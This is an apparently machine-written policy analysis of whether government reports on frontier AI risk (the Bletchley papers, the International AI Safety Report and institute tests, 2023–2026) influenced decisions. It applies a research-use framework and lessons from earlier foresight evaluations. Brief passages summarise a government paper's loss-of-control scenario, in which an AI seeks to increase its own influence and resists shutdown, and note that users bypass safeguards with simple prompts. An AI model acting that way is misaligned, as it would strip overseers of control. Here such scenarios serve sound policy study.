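# Whether government reports on frontier AI risk have shaped policy, 2023 to 2026

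## What the reports were, and how influence on a decision can be traced

Since October 2023 governments and international bodies have published a series of reports on what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models can do, how fast they are improving and what harm they might cause. The British government began the series with papers for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and has since paid for or hosted much of the work. American agencies, the state of California and a group of experts from about thirty countries have contributed most of the rest. Over the same three years governments founded testing institutes, negotiated summit texts and passed a few laws. British ministers also promised a bill on frontier AI in 2024 but had not introduced it two years later. Most of the reports were meant to inform decisions of this kind. This section defines the terms needed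 to discuss whether they did, then explains how to weigh the evidence.

### Terms and institutions

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, set the official British definition of "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition has no fixed threshold, so what it covers changes as new models are released. In 2023 it covered mainly the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, and it excluded powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. "General-purpose AI" is a broader term for any AI that can do many different tasks, whether or not it is among the most advanced. EU law uses this term, as does the International AI Safety Report (2025), a research synthesis by 100 experts led by the computer scientist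 Yoshua Bengio.

Foresight is organised work on possible futures, meant to inform present decisions. Horizon scanning is the part of foresight that looks systematically for early signs of change, threats and opportunities. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* adds that horizon scanning should look beyond the current parliamentary term. Many government documents on AI risk do not fit that description because they measure existing models. This report therefore uses the broader term "scanning report" for any government or international publication that surveys or tests frontier AI for emerging capabilities and risks.

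The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet and runs the British government's foresight work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for AI policy and is the parent department of the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, to test frontier models, and renamed it on 14 February 2025. *Our First Year*, by its director and its chief technology officer at the time, Ilott and Leung, reports that it evaluated 16 models in its first year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the total after two years at more than 30. AISI does not issue safety certificates, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material.

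AISI's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late November 2026 its name had changed again, and NIST's official description of it was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This was probably because of an executive order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence"; Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, described NASA's hurry to comply with the order. This report uses CAISI, the name that appears in most of the documents.

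CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests their models for risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It must also defend American interests against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI therefore both produces evidence about risk and takes part in the argument over what governments should do about it.

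### The reports and the decisions

The last column of the table lists the decision that each report may have influenced. Each pairing is there to be examined and is not a claim that the report had an influence.

| Date | Report | Producer | Commissioner | Intended reader | Decision to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | *Frontier AI*, discussion paper | DSIT | UK government, as summit host | Summit participants | Bletchley Declaration and founding of AISI, November 2023 |
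| October 2023 | *Future risks of frontier AI* (Annex A to the discussion paper) | GO-Science | UK government | Summit participants | The same |
| Posted 28 April 2025 | *AI 2030 Scenarios* (Annex C) | GO-Science | UK government | Policy officials | Planning in British departments |
| May 2024 | International AI Safety Report, interim version | Bengio and expert writers; secretariat at AISI | UK government, after 30 countries agreed on a report at Bletchley | Policymakers | Seoul summit texts, May 2024 |
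| Late 2024 | Joint tests of models before release | US and British institutes | The two governments | Governments and developers | US testing policy after January 2025 |
| 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, full version | As for the interim version | As for the interim version | Policymakers | Paris summit, February 2025; work at the United Nations; EU code of practice, July 2025 |
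| June 2025 | California's expert report on frontier AI policy | A working group of academics | Governor Gavin Newsom | State lawmakers | California's frontier AI law, September 2025 |
| Late 2025 | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | AI Security Institute | UK government | Governments, industry, the public | British frontier AI bill, promised in 2024 |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Bengio and expert writers | Participating governments | Policymakers | Summit and United Nations decisions, 2026 |
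| April 2026 | Test of Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | UK government | Governments and industry | British response to the model |
| 2025 to late 2026 | Assessments of Chinese models (DeepSeek, GLM) | CAISI | US administration | US agencies and industry | US testing agreements, May 2026 |

### Three kinds of use

People who ask whether a report "was used" often mean different things. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven meanings, which later scholars rearranged. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) lists five kinds of use, four from Weiss and one from others, but most people work with three: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic.

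A town council can use a study of flood risk in three ways. The use is instrumental if the study changes a specific decision, as when the council moves a planned school to higher ground because the study shows that the original site would flood. The use is conceptual if the study changes how officials understand a problem, though nobody can trace a specific decision to it. For example, over several years the town's planners might come to treat flooding as a housing problem, where before they had left it to the drains department. The use is symbolic if the council had already agreed to sell the site and then quoted the study to justify the sale, or if it ordered the study mainly to show that it was doing something.

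Weiss expected the first kind of use to be rare. In a passage that the National Research Council quotes, she wrote that it takes "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for research to influence a policy decision directly. More often, she thought, ideas slowly filter into the way officials define a problem and the options they consider. She did not assume that this was good, since those ideas can be oversimplified or wrong. Symbolic use can also have a benefit, because, as the Council points out, when officials argue from evidence, even in defence of a settled view, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence.

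According to the Council, the boundaries between these categories blur in practice, and officials themselves probably could not say precisely which kind of use they had made of a document. Landry et al., in *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, report the criticism that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories. A vague claim that a report "changed the conversation" can always be classed as conceptual use, which is a reason to ask for evidence as strict as for the other two categories. The kind of use is also separate from the strength of the evidence for it, since a symbolic use may be well documented while a real instrumental use may have left almost no record.

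### Five grades of evidence

Researchers have tried to grade influence before. *The ladder of research utilization* (Knott and Wildavsky, 1980) has seven rungs, from officials receiving a piece of research to the research having an impact. *Knowledge in process?*, a study of local health policy, compares the ladder with the three kinds of use and finds no obvious rung for the symbolic kind. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 144 studies of research and health policy and found that some scored each case, for instance by how well documents or decision-makers corroborated the claimed influence, or by how much the research mattered compared with other factors.

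The five grades for the AI cases borrow from this work, but they are this reference's own yardstick and have no standing in the literature. From weakest to strongest they are:

1. Sequence: the report came before the decision.
2. Citation: the documents of the decision cite the report.
3. Carried-over content: a specific finding, number or clause passes from the report into the decision.
4. Testimony: people who took part in the decision say that the report mattered.
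5. Counterfactual: there is reason to think that without the report the decision would have been different.

A hypothetical example shows how useful each is. In March, a government institute that tests AI models publishes a report. One of its many findings is that most serious faults in new models are discovered within 17 days of release. In September, the technology ministry issues a rule requiring developers to staff an emergency line for the first 17 days after every release.

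A report published in March could have influenced a decision made in September, but so could anything else that happened before September, such as a hacking scandal in June. The order of events is therefore mainly useful for ruling reports out. Even then, officials may have seen a draft months before the public did, so the relevant date is when they saw it, not when the report was published.

Next, the ministry's explanatory note cites the report in a footnote, which shows that somebody in the ministry knew of it. But an official who has already settled on a rule will look for respectable sources to support it, and a footnote added for that reason looks the same as one citing a report that shaped the rule.

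The number 17 is better evidence because it is an unusual length for a legal deadline. If no earlier rule or company policy contains it, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A 30-day period would be much weaker evidence, because regulators often use it. It is still worth checking whether the institute and the ministry both took the figure from a common source, such as an academic paper.

Then the official who drafted the rule tells a parliamentary committee that she had written seven days in her draft and changed it after reading the report. She was in a position to know, her claim is specific, and she gains nothing obvious by making it. The same statement from the institute's director would carry less weight. This also affects how far existing research can be relied on, because Newson and colleagues found that studies that start from a piece of research most often ask the researchers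 themselves about its impact.

Finally, the ministry's archive contains a February draft with a figure of seven days and an April draft with 17. The hacking scandal came after both. There is now good reason to think that the figure would have stayed at seven days without the report. There is no reason to think that the rule itself depended on the report, because the February draft already included the emergency line. The report changed one number in a measure that the ministry wanted anyway. Claims of influence often leave out this distinction, and a report's admirers can easily treat evidence that it changed a rule as evidence that it caused the rule.

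A case can meet a higher grade without meeting the lower ones. For example, a ministry may copy a clause without acknowledgement, so the content carries over without a citation. The top grade always rests on judgement because, as Newson and colleagues note, there is no control group. The best available substitutes are earlier drafts, similar governments that had no such report, and the timing of other events. The grades are also biased towards instrumental use, because methods that look for provable links tend to find it and miss indirect use. A slow change in how officials think will usually leave little evidence besides testimony.

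### Why attribution is hard

In most of the AI cases, the government that commissioned the report also made the decision. The British government commissioned the Bletchley papers, hosted the summit and set up AISI, which then supplied the secretariat for the international report. When such a report and decision agree, the report may have persuaded the government, or the government may have asked for a report on a course it already favoured. A citation of the report does not show which happened. Content that appears in both can also mislead, because the policy team may have supplied it to the report. Evidence of what ministers intended before work on the report began helps to distinguish the two.

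The same closeness hides influence that did occur. Ilott and Leung describe AISI's evaluations as a basis for governments to decide whether and how to intervene, but they also say that AISI cannot publish all of its results. A private briefing may influence a minister without leaving a trace in any public document. Officials may also draw on research without knowing it. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a research-based curriculum but is unaware of the research. A missing citation is therefore only weak evidence against influence.

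Some of the reports also give decision-makers little to copy. The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence and, on principle, recommends no specific policy. Lawmakers can still take a definition or a category of risk from it, but they are unlikely to take a whole clause, so a search for copied content will find less than it would for a report with numbered recommendations.

Other events in the same months may also explain a decision. In May 2026 NIST announced an agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI would test their models before release, although the Trump administration had until then preferred to leave the industry alone. *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, identifies the apparent deciding factor as Anthropic's announcement that its model Mythos was too good at finding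 software vulnerabilities to be released publicly. The article adds that David Sacks, the White House "AI czar", had left in March and that other officials had taken over AI policy. CAISI had also published evaluations before May. Judged only by the order of events, the announcement, the change of staff and the evaluations explain the agreement equally well.

Elections can outweigh every other influence on a decision. The 2024 Republican platform, quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. When a party promises a repeal before an election and carries it out afterwards, no technical report is needed to explain the decision, even if some came out in between.

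The choice of cases can bias the result too. Newson and colleagues found that studies tracing research forward into policy mostly picked cases where an impact seemed likely, and a focus on the research can lead to overstating its role. Working backwards from the decision gives a fairer view of rival causes, but may fail to isolate the influence of any single report. The AI cases should be traced in both directions, and should include warnings that no decision followed. The influence of those warnings is hard to grade because there is no decision text to search for citations or borrowed numbers. Ministers may have read the warning and chosen to wait, or it may never have reached them, and an outsider can seldom tell which without testimony or internal papers.

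## What earlier evaluations of government foresight lead one to expect

Governments commissioned reports about the future long before frontier AI existed, and a few researchers have studied what became of them. Their findings give a rough idea of how much influence to expect from a scanning report. The comparison is loose because the older reports were mostly about conditions decades ahead, in areas such as flooding or transport, whereas many of the AI reports give test results for existing models, which officials may find easier to use than a scenario for the 2080s. Either kind of report affects policy only if someone outside the team that wrote it acts on it.

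### Eight British projects

The most detailed evaluation concerns Foresight, the British government's programme of long-range studies. In early 2008 the unit that ran the programme asked the Public Policy Group at the London School of Economics (LSE) to review its work. The resulting report, *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008), covered eight projects that the unit had completed since 2002. It drew on web surveys and about fifty interviews with researchers and with people who might have used the research. To check what people had told them, the reviewers also searched the web and the press for references to each project.

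| Rating | Project | What the reviewers found in government |
|---|---|---|
| Major and consistent across sectors | Future Flooding (April 2004) | Shaped a national strategy; about a third of all references on government websites |
| Major and consistent across sectors | Tackling Obesities (October 2007) | Shaped a national strategy three months later |
| Major but uneven | Infectious Diseases (April 2006) | New joint work on plant and animal disease |
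| Major but uneven | Brain Science, Addiction and Drugs (July 2005) | Many references, but no specific effect on policy |
| Moderate | Intelligent Infrastructure (January 2006) | References from only seven central government bodies |
| Moderate | Cyber Trust (June 2004) | No major specific effect |
| Moderate | Cognitive Systems (April 2002) | References thinly spread over many bodies; no major specific effect |
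| Low or uncertain | Electromagnetic Spectrum (April 2004) | Lowest on every measure |

The nearest thing to a success rate in this literature is two projects out of eight. The eight were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent.

The ratings also depend heavily on how visible a project was. Brain Science came third for the number of departments that mentioned it online, among them the Home Office and the Treasury. But the reviewers could not identify any major or specific effect on policy, and one academic wondered whether the work had died. On the five grades of evidence, the evidence for the project reaches only citation, so a stricter reader would rate it lower. The reviewers' comparison with the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, has a similar weakness. Government websites referred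 to the Foresight flooding report far more often than to the watchdog's report on flood defences, but the Foresight report had been out for nearly four years and the watchdog's for less than one.

Both of the leading projects finished shortly before the government published a major strategy on the same subject. In the obesity case the gap was three months, from October 2007 to January 2008, which left little time for officials to read a long report and rethink a strategy. The reviewers describe a more direct influence, through lead researchers from the project who also chaired and guided the advisory panels overseeing the writing of the strategy. Even so, one academic doubted how much of the research had reached the strategy, and a senior official could not separate the report's effect from that of the growing attention to obesity in general. The Department of Health and the Prime Minister's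 office were also both working on food policy at the time, so the report may have succeeded because ministers already wanted a strategy.

The flooding, obesity and infectious disease projects each found what the reviewers call a natural home in a department, but other projects did not. One interviewee said that follow-up to the spectrum project had mostly fallen between departments, and another remembered that Brain Science had launched with fanfare and then lost momentum. Nearly four-fifths of survey respondents agreed that the programme could do more to sustain its impact after a project ended. Departmental ownership also has drawbacks. Public health experts feared that the Department of Health, which they thought too attentive to hospitals and drug companies, would be unable to deliver the broad response to obesity that the report recommended.

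Infectious Diseases mainly changed how people worked. It brought together government scientists who dealt separately with plant, animal and human disease, and some of them later developed a handheld device for diagnosing plant and animal diseases, with £1.5 million of government money over three years. One senior government scientist told the reviewers that his or her group would not have thought of the device without spending time with colleagues from animal and human health. This is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without the project. However, the project did not feed directly into any prominent government strategy.

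A researcher said that the Department for Transport had used scenarios from Intelligent Infrastructure, a study of future transport, in its strategic business planning. The reviewers looked for somebody at the department who could confirm this and found nobody. The researcher may have been wrong, or the officials who used the scenarios may have moved on, since interviewees complained that civil servants changed jobs quickly. The department did put about £1.6 million into a later research programme on intelligent transport, but the reviewers found it difficult to connect Intelligent Infrastructure with any policy under development.

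### The flooding report

Future Flooding is the strongest case in the review and the one the reviewers examined in most detail. The project team described four possible futures for flood risk in the UK. In the worst, annual losses could rise by up to £27 billion by the 2080s if policy stayed the same. The team estimated that a mix of measures could keep average annual damage to around £2 billion. In March 2005, eleven months after the report came out, the government published *Making Space for Water*, a flood strategy for England.

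The reviewers asked officials who had used the report which parts of it went into the strategy. Three or four key officials all named, without prompting, the scale of investment the government would need. Interviewees also generally agreed that the strategy took its "portfolio" approach from the report. This approach combines engineering works with softer measures such as financial incentives.

The same officials also qualified the claim. The portfolio idea predated the project, which in their view made it mainstream in government. The environment department, Defra, and the Environment Agency had been modelling flood risk since 2001, and the project reused their methods and data. Some of what the government took from the report was therefore its own earlier work, brought together and presented to a wider audience. One official called the report "30 to 40 per cent significant" among the research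 that the government used. Influence can't be measured that precisely, but this official valued the report and still gave it less than half the credit. Another thought that without the project the government would eventually have produced a strategy anyway, but a less comprehensive one.

Civil servants also said that the report had partly influenced a Treasury decision to spend more on flood risk. In their summary, Dunleavy and colleagues put the new budget at £800 million a year for three years, and elsewhere they describe a rise from £500 million to £800 million a year. In the detailed case study, however, they write that the Treasury added £200 million, bringing the total to £800 million over three years. These figures conflict, so the amount of money involved is uncertain. The evidence that the report influenced the decision is stronger. Members of the project team met Treasury officials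 two or three times, and most interviewees thought the report had been integral to getting the Treasury's agreement, although none gave it sole credit. Flooding was the only one of the eight projects for which the reviewers found a specific effect on a Treasury decision.

Two remarks from the interviews complicate the Treasury story. An official said the Treasury would not consider a request for more money without supporting research. Defra may therefore have used the report to win an argument it already wanted to make, a use somewhere between instrumental and symbolic. Another interviewee believed the team had deliberately presented the costs in a confusing way to avoid alarming the Treasury. If so, the pending funding decision influenced what the report said.

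The team had also avoided making recommendations. One interviewee thought it was probably a good thing that Defra believed it was coming up with the ideas itself. The International AI Safety Report likewise recommends no specific policy. The flooding case suggests that such a report can still have a large effect, but that officials may come to regard its ideas as their own and stop mentioning the source.

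### Evidence from other countries

*Success factors for achieving policy impact in foresight studies* (Cox, Swift and Rhisiart, 2015) is much broader but less detailed. The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) commissioned the paper because it was preparing a large foresight study and wanted policymakers to use it. Cox, Swift and Rhisiart reviewed literature on 147 foresight studies around the world and interviewed fifteen experts by telephone for 30 to 45 minutes each.

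Cox and colleagues concluded that foresight changes how officials make policy more than it changes the policies themselves. For instance, it introduces people who would not otherwise meet, or gets a ministry used to looking further ahead. In New Zealand it became the accepted method for developing science and innovation strategy. They attribute the difference partly to the many other influences on policy, such as changes in political priorities. Part of the difference may also be that effects on process are easier for evaluators to see. Participants notice a new network while a project is still running, but the effects of a policy may take years to appear, and by then few people will connect them with the project. The review does include reports of large effects on outcomes. One interviewee credited a 1960s study with persuading Germany to support the creation of the European Space Agency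 instead of its own space programme. That would be a remarkable case of instrumental use, but the review's evidence for it is one person's account half a century later.

Cox and colleagues also list 17 factors that help a foresight study to influence policy. Seven are the responsibility of the commissioner alone, including a clear link to the policy agenda, a representative of the client on the research team, and political and policy ownership. Four more are shared between commissioners and researchers. A good study can therefore fail to influence policy for reasons that its researchers do not control. The list is based on a literature review and fifteen interviews, so it reflects what experts and earlier writers believed to matter. These methods could not test whether studies with these features do better than studies without them. One of the factors is measuring a study's impact to increase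 its perceived value, which suggests that some people in the field see evaluation partly as promotion.

In *Impact of technology foresight*, a review of foresight on innovation policy for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Cassingena Harper (2013) also concluded that foresight is most useful when its advice arrives in time for the policy cycle and its sponsors have strong links to senior policymakers. She looked at national programmes that had been evaluated, and found that formal evaluations were few and limited in scope. Some involved panels of international experts, while others were little more than self-assessment. The evaluations gave some support for using foresight to set research priorities and build consensus, but little evidence about its eventual effect on innovation, which takes a long time to appear and is hard to separate from the effect of other policies.

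Accurate foresight can also fail to influence policy. The School of International Futures (SOIF), which advises governments and companies on foresight, found that many planning exercises had identified pandemics as a key issue before COVID-19, but governments had failed to act on the warning or sustain their attention to it. SOIF's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) draws on case studies of eight countries, interviews and a practitioner workshop. SOIF's *Developing foresight ecosystems* explains that GO-Science commissioned this research after finding little evidence about the impact of foresight. The study did not fill that gap. Its interviews suggested that policymakers valued foresight, but it was much harder to show that a particular piece of work had caused a particular policy change. SOIF notes that Singapore, which has one of the longest-standing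 foresight systems, recovered from the global financial crisis faster than other countries. But Singapore differs from them in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that foresight helped.

*Understanding Foresight-Policy Interactions* (Priebe, Veit and Warnke, 2024) examines why German ministries so seldom absorb the foresight they pay for. It draws on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 31 civil servants, including at least one from every federal ministry. Most had already commissioned foresight studies or worked in a foresight group. Across the government, 35 civil servants worked mainly on foresight, and the ministries were spending more than €10 million a year on it. The paper describes much of this work as "loose ends", meaning that ministries carry it out but nobody connects it to policy drafting. The study did not try to measure the effect of foresight on decisions.

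The way ministries usually draft policy explains much of this. One ministry writes the first draft alone, and the others later check it for conflicts with their own interests, so a report on a problem that spans several ministries has no obvious recipient. One interviewee compared foresight to a king without a kingdom. Many of the officials doubted that a legal duty to use foresight would help, because they expected ministries to comply only on paper. They had more faith in the coalition agreement, the programme that the governing parties sign when they take office, because it determines most of a ministry's daily work. When the 2013 agreement mentioned foresight, ministries set up new units for it.

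Priebe and colleagues also argue that the foresight literature pays too little attention to legitimation, which largely matches symbolic use. Officials negotiating with other ministries will tend to pick out the parts of a study that support their existing position. Priebe and colleagues cite a South Korean study by Heo and Seo, who wrote that foresight sometimes becomes a way to put off contentious decisions. The legitimation argument comes from earlier research, not from the 31 interviews. It is a good reason to look for symbolic use, but it doesn't show how common such use is.

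Some more recent publications propose remedies without measuring impact. The IBM Center for the Business of Government's *Embedding strategic foresight into strategic planning and management* (2025) contains 27 recommendations for connecting foresight with the planning that drives government decisions. Its author, Bert George, drew them from cases, existing research and his own experience. De Vito and Taffoni wrote in 2023 that governments still used foresight piecemeal, mainly to set agendas and formulate policy. In a 2026 article, which the Australia and New Zealand School of Government summarised in *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), they propose conditions under which officials could accept foresight as evidence, including explicit methods and a good fit with local needs. Their framework may help people design better foresight studies, but it includes no new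 measurement of how often officials use them.

### How much weight the evaluations can bear

The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from organisations that do foresight themselves and would probably prefer to hear that it works. The Foresight unit paid for the LSE review of its own projects. EU-OSHA produces foresight studies, GO-Science runs the British programme, and the German Chancellery, which funded Priebe and colleagues, has a foresight unit. The LSE review was at first confidential, however, and it contains plenty of criticism. Any bias from the sponsors probably made foresight look more influential than it was, so the modest findings deserve more trust than the enthusiastic ones.

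Most of the evidence is also self-reported, and different methods can produce opposite results. Charities and community groups mentioned the flooding report online more often than any other kind of organisation. Survey respondents, most of them academics or officials, gave that group the lowest score for impact. Dunleavy and colleagues admitted they could not reconcile the two results.

None of these evaluations compared a ministry that received a report with a similar ministry that did not, so good timing and a committed department may be signs of political interest more than causes of influence. The evaluations also took place at different times after publication. The LSE team rated the obesity project after only seven months, whereas Cox and colleagues recommend monitoring effects over several years. The oldest of the AI reports dates only from October 2023, so some of their effects may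 not have appeared yet. The OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy, and Malta* lists the poor state of evaluation as an obstacle to making foresight part of policymaking.

### Six expectations for the AI cases

The evaluations support six expectations, some much better than others.

1. Few reports have large, traceable effects. In the LSE review two projects out of eight did, and the reviewers had every opportunity to find more. One or two such reports among the AI cases would fit this expectation. If most of the AI reports turned out to have changed a specific decision, it would be wrong.

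2. A report has a better chance if it appears shortly before a scheduled decision. Both of the leading British projects did so, and Cassingena Harper reached the same conclusion from national programmes elsewhere. A well-timed AI report that left no mark would count against this, as would an influential one that appeared when no decision was due.

3. Reports change processes more than outcomes. In the AI cases, new teams, testing arrangements and regular meetings should be more common than new legal duties. The founding of a testing institute is hard to classify, because it is a specific decision about how a government will gather evidence. A binding rule that would not exist without a report would be the clearest exception.

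4. A named policy owner helps. An owner here is a department or official with both the responsibility and the power to act on the findings. Simply addressing a report to "policymakers" does not give it one. The expectation would fail if reports without an owner did as well as the others.

5. Much of the use is symbolic. The theory behind this is good, but none of these evaluations counted how often it happens. If it holds, several of the AI reports should turn out to support decisions that ministers had already made.

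6. Users often cannot confirm what producers claim. The LSE reviewers met this problem with the transport scenarios. They met it again when flood researchers said that the Environment Agency had promised to rerun their models every five years, which the reviewers could not confirm with the agency. But they also wrote that users had on the whole corroborated the researchers' claims, so "often" may be too strong. In the AI cases, at least some of the uses that institutes and authors claim should lack support from the governments concerned.

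## The discussion papers for the Bletchley summit, October and November 2023

On 25 and 26 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published three papers on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. It wanted them to inform the discussions at the summit, according to the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. By 2 November the countries attending had agreed the Bletchley Declaration, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had founded what is now the AI Security Institute, and the summit had backed an international scientific report. The government had settled most of the summit's agenda before it published the papers, so the timing of these events doesn't show that the papers led to them.

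### The three papers

DSIT wrote the main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, which sorts the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. On misuse, DSIT expected frontier AI to make attacks easier for people with little skill, but thought the models of 2023 gave them only limited help. Those models' advice on cyberattacks often contained made-up information. It was also unclear whether a chatbot gave a would-be maker of biological weapons more information than a web search would, because studies had not yet controlled for what people could find by searching.

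DSIT described two ways people might lose control of AI. Organisations might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or better at them, until taking those decisions back becomes too difficult. Or an AI system might act to increase its own influence. It would need both a disposition to do so, whether from a malicious user or a flaw in its training, and enough capability to succeed against countermeasures. DSIT judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capability, and called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

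DSIT was more confident about the poor state of safety work. Developers tested their models ad hoc, without established standards, and users could often get round the safeguards with simple prompts. Governments had little capacity to check models themselves. DSIT compared the developers' incentives to those behind carbon emissions, because a company that doesn't bear the full cost of a harm will spend too little on preventing it. The paper proposed no regulation and mainly concluded that the risks needed more research.

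GO-Science, part of the UK government, contributed *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Its staff researched the paper between April and September 2023 and consulted more than 50 experts. They found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, but reported that many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI would first have to gain control of something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and then defeat any attempt to stop it. GO-Science also noted that there were no agreed metrics for the most worrying characteristics, such as autonomy or the ability to avoid being shut down.

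Two passages in the GO-Science paper fit poorly with the summit's focus. One is a warning that many people who predicted the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, had a commercial interest in it. The other is an argument that it is inefficient to concentrate on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear, near-term ones. The paper also outlines five scenarios for 2030, which GO-Science later published in full.

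The third paper is the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. Generative AI creates new content, such as text or images. The paper draws partly on intelligence assessments and covers only about the next 18 months. Its main finding is that generative AI is more likely to amplify existing risks than create new ones. It judges that cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images are the most likely to cause harm and would have the greatest impact.

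Annex B called it "unlikely", which it defines as a 25 to 35 per cent chance, that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. The paper called it "highly likely", or 80 to 90 per cent, that regulation around the world was failing to anticipate future developments. It did not discuss loss of control.

### What the government had decided before publication

The government already had a taskforce on advanced AI. Ministers renamed it from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the government had already invested £100 million in it.

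Preparations for the summit were also well advanced. On 4 September the UK government (2023) published five objectives for the event, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action. Early that month Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal talks about the summit, and two representatives of the Prime Minister began discussions with other countries and leading AI companies.

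The UK government first published its introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 25 September, a month before the papers. It names misuse and loss of control as the two risks on which the summit would focus. The online version dates from 31 October, but officials probably did not change this passage after September. The same passage is in an October copy, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the online text still describes a public question session on 2 October as upcoming. The AI Safety Summit (2023) website appears to date the summit programme to 16 October, which would also put it before the papers.

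The taskforce, the summit and its scope therefore all came before publication, and all three were public before the end of September, the last month of GO-Science's research. GO-Science had been at work since April, so it could still have influenced these decisions through drafts, conversations or briefings to ministers. Neither Sunak's speech nor the summit documents mention such a briefing.

The papers contain signs that the agenda shaped them. GO-Science wrote that it was using "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI, so the government had chosen the definition before GO-Science finished its paper. The DSIT paper opens with almost the same sentences as the scope document, beginning with a technological revolution that will change how people live and work, though officials in one department may have just reused a convenient introduction. In both cases the papers took their language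 from the policy, or shared a source with it, so any resemblance between the papers and later decisions is weaker evidence that the papers influenced those decisions.

### The wording of the Declaration

On 1 November the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the EU had agreed the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) does not cite the discussion papers, so any case for their influence has to rest on wording. The most useful passages are those on points where the papers differ from the September scope document, because a passage that resembles both could have drawn on either.

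| Passage in the Declaration | The October papers | The scope document | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI includes "relevant specific narrow AI" | DSIT limits its definition to general-purpose models | Covers some narrow AI | Scope document |
| Risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" | DSIT adds societal harms as a third group | The same two risks | Scope document |
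| Particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Discussed at length | Given as examples of misuse | Either |
| Frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation" | DSIT lists disinformation under misuse; Annex B expects AI to amplify existing risks | Leaves misinformation to other forums | Papers |
| Capabilities are poorly understood and hard to predict | The same point, with evidence | The same point, without evidence | Either |
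| Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Catastrophe possible but disputed | Significant harm, including loss of life | Papers, but without their doubts |
| Need for metrics, safety tests and public sector capability | All three lacking or underdeveloped | Evaluation and new standards among the objectives | Papers, slightly |

The passage on narrow AI is the best evidence in the table of where the Declaration's definition came from. The Declaration and the scope document both cover narrow systems that could cause harm. The DSIT paper deliberately left narrow systems out, although it briefly discussed biological design tools under misuse. If the Declaration's drafters had taken their definition from the DSIT paper, they would have had to put narrow systems back in, so it is much simpler to suppose that they used the scope document.

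In the scope document, the government acknowledges that it built on existing definitions from companies and civil society. Four AI companies had given one in July 2023, when they launched an industry body. Their definition, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, covers large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can do a wide variety of tasks. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that month that the term "frontier model" excluded existing models from regulation. The government's definition partly meets his objection because it covers models that "match or exceed" the best of the day, which includes the leading existing models.

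The Declaration's reference to disinformation is the part most likely to have come from the papers. The scope document puts misinformation among the wider problems that other forums should handle, whereas the DSIT paper treats deliberate disinformation as a misuse of frontier AI. The verb "amplify" also recalls the main finding of Annex B. But concern about disinformation was widespread in 2023, when several countries were preparing for elections, and any of the 28 countries could have asked for the phrase. People at the UK government's own pre-summit events also raised the issue, according to its summary of those events, *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

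The same difficulty affects the word "catastrophic". Earlier in 2023 hundreds of AI experts had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Sunak quoted it in his speech. The papers' main addition to the public debate was an account of how far experts disagreed about such risks, and none of that disagreement appears in the Declaration. This doesn't prove that the negotiators ignored the papers, since diplomatic texts seldom report scientific disputes.

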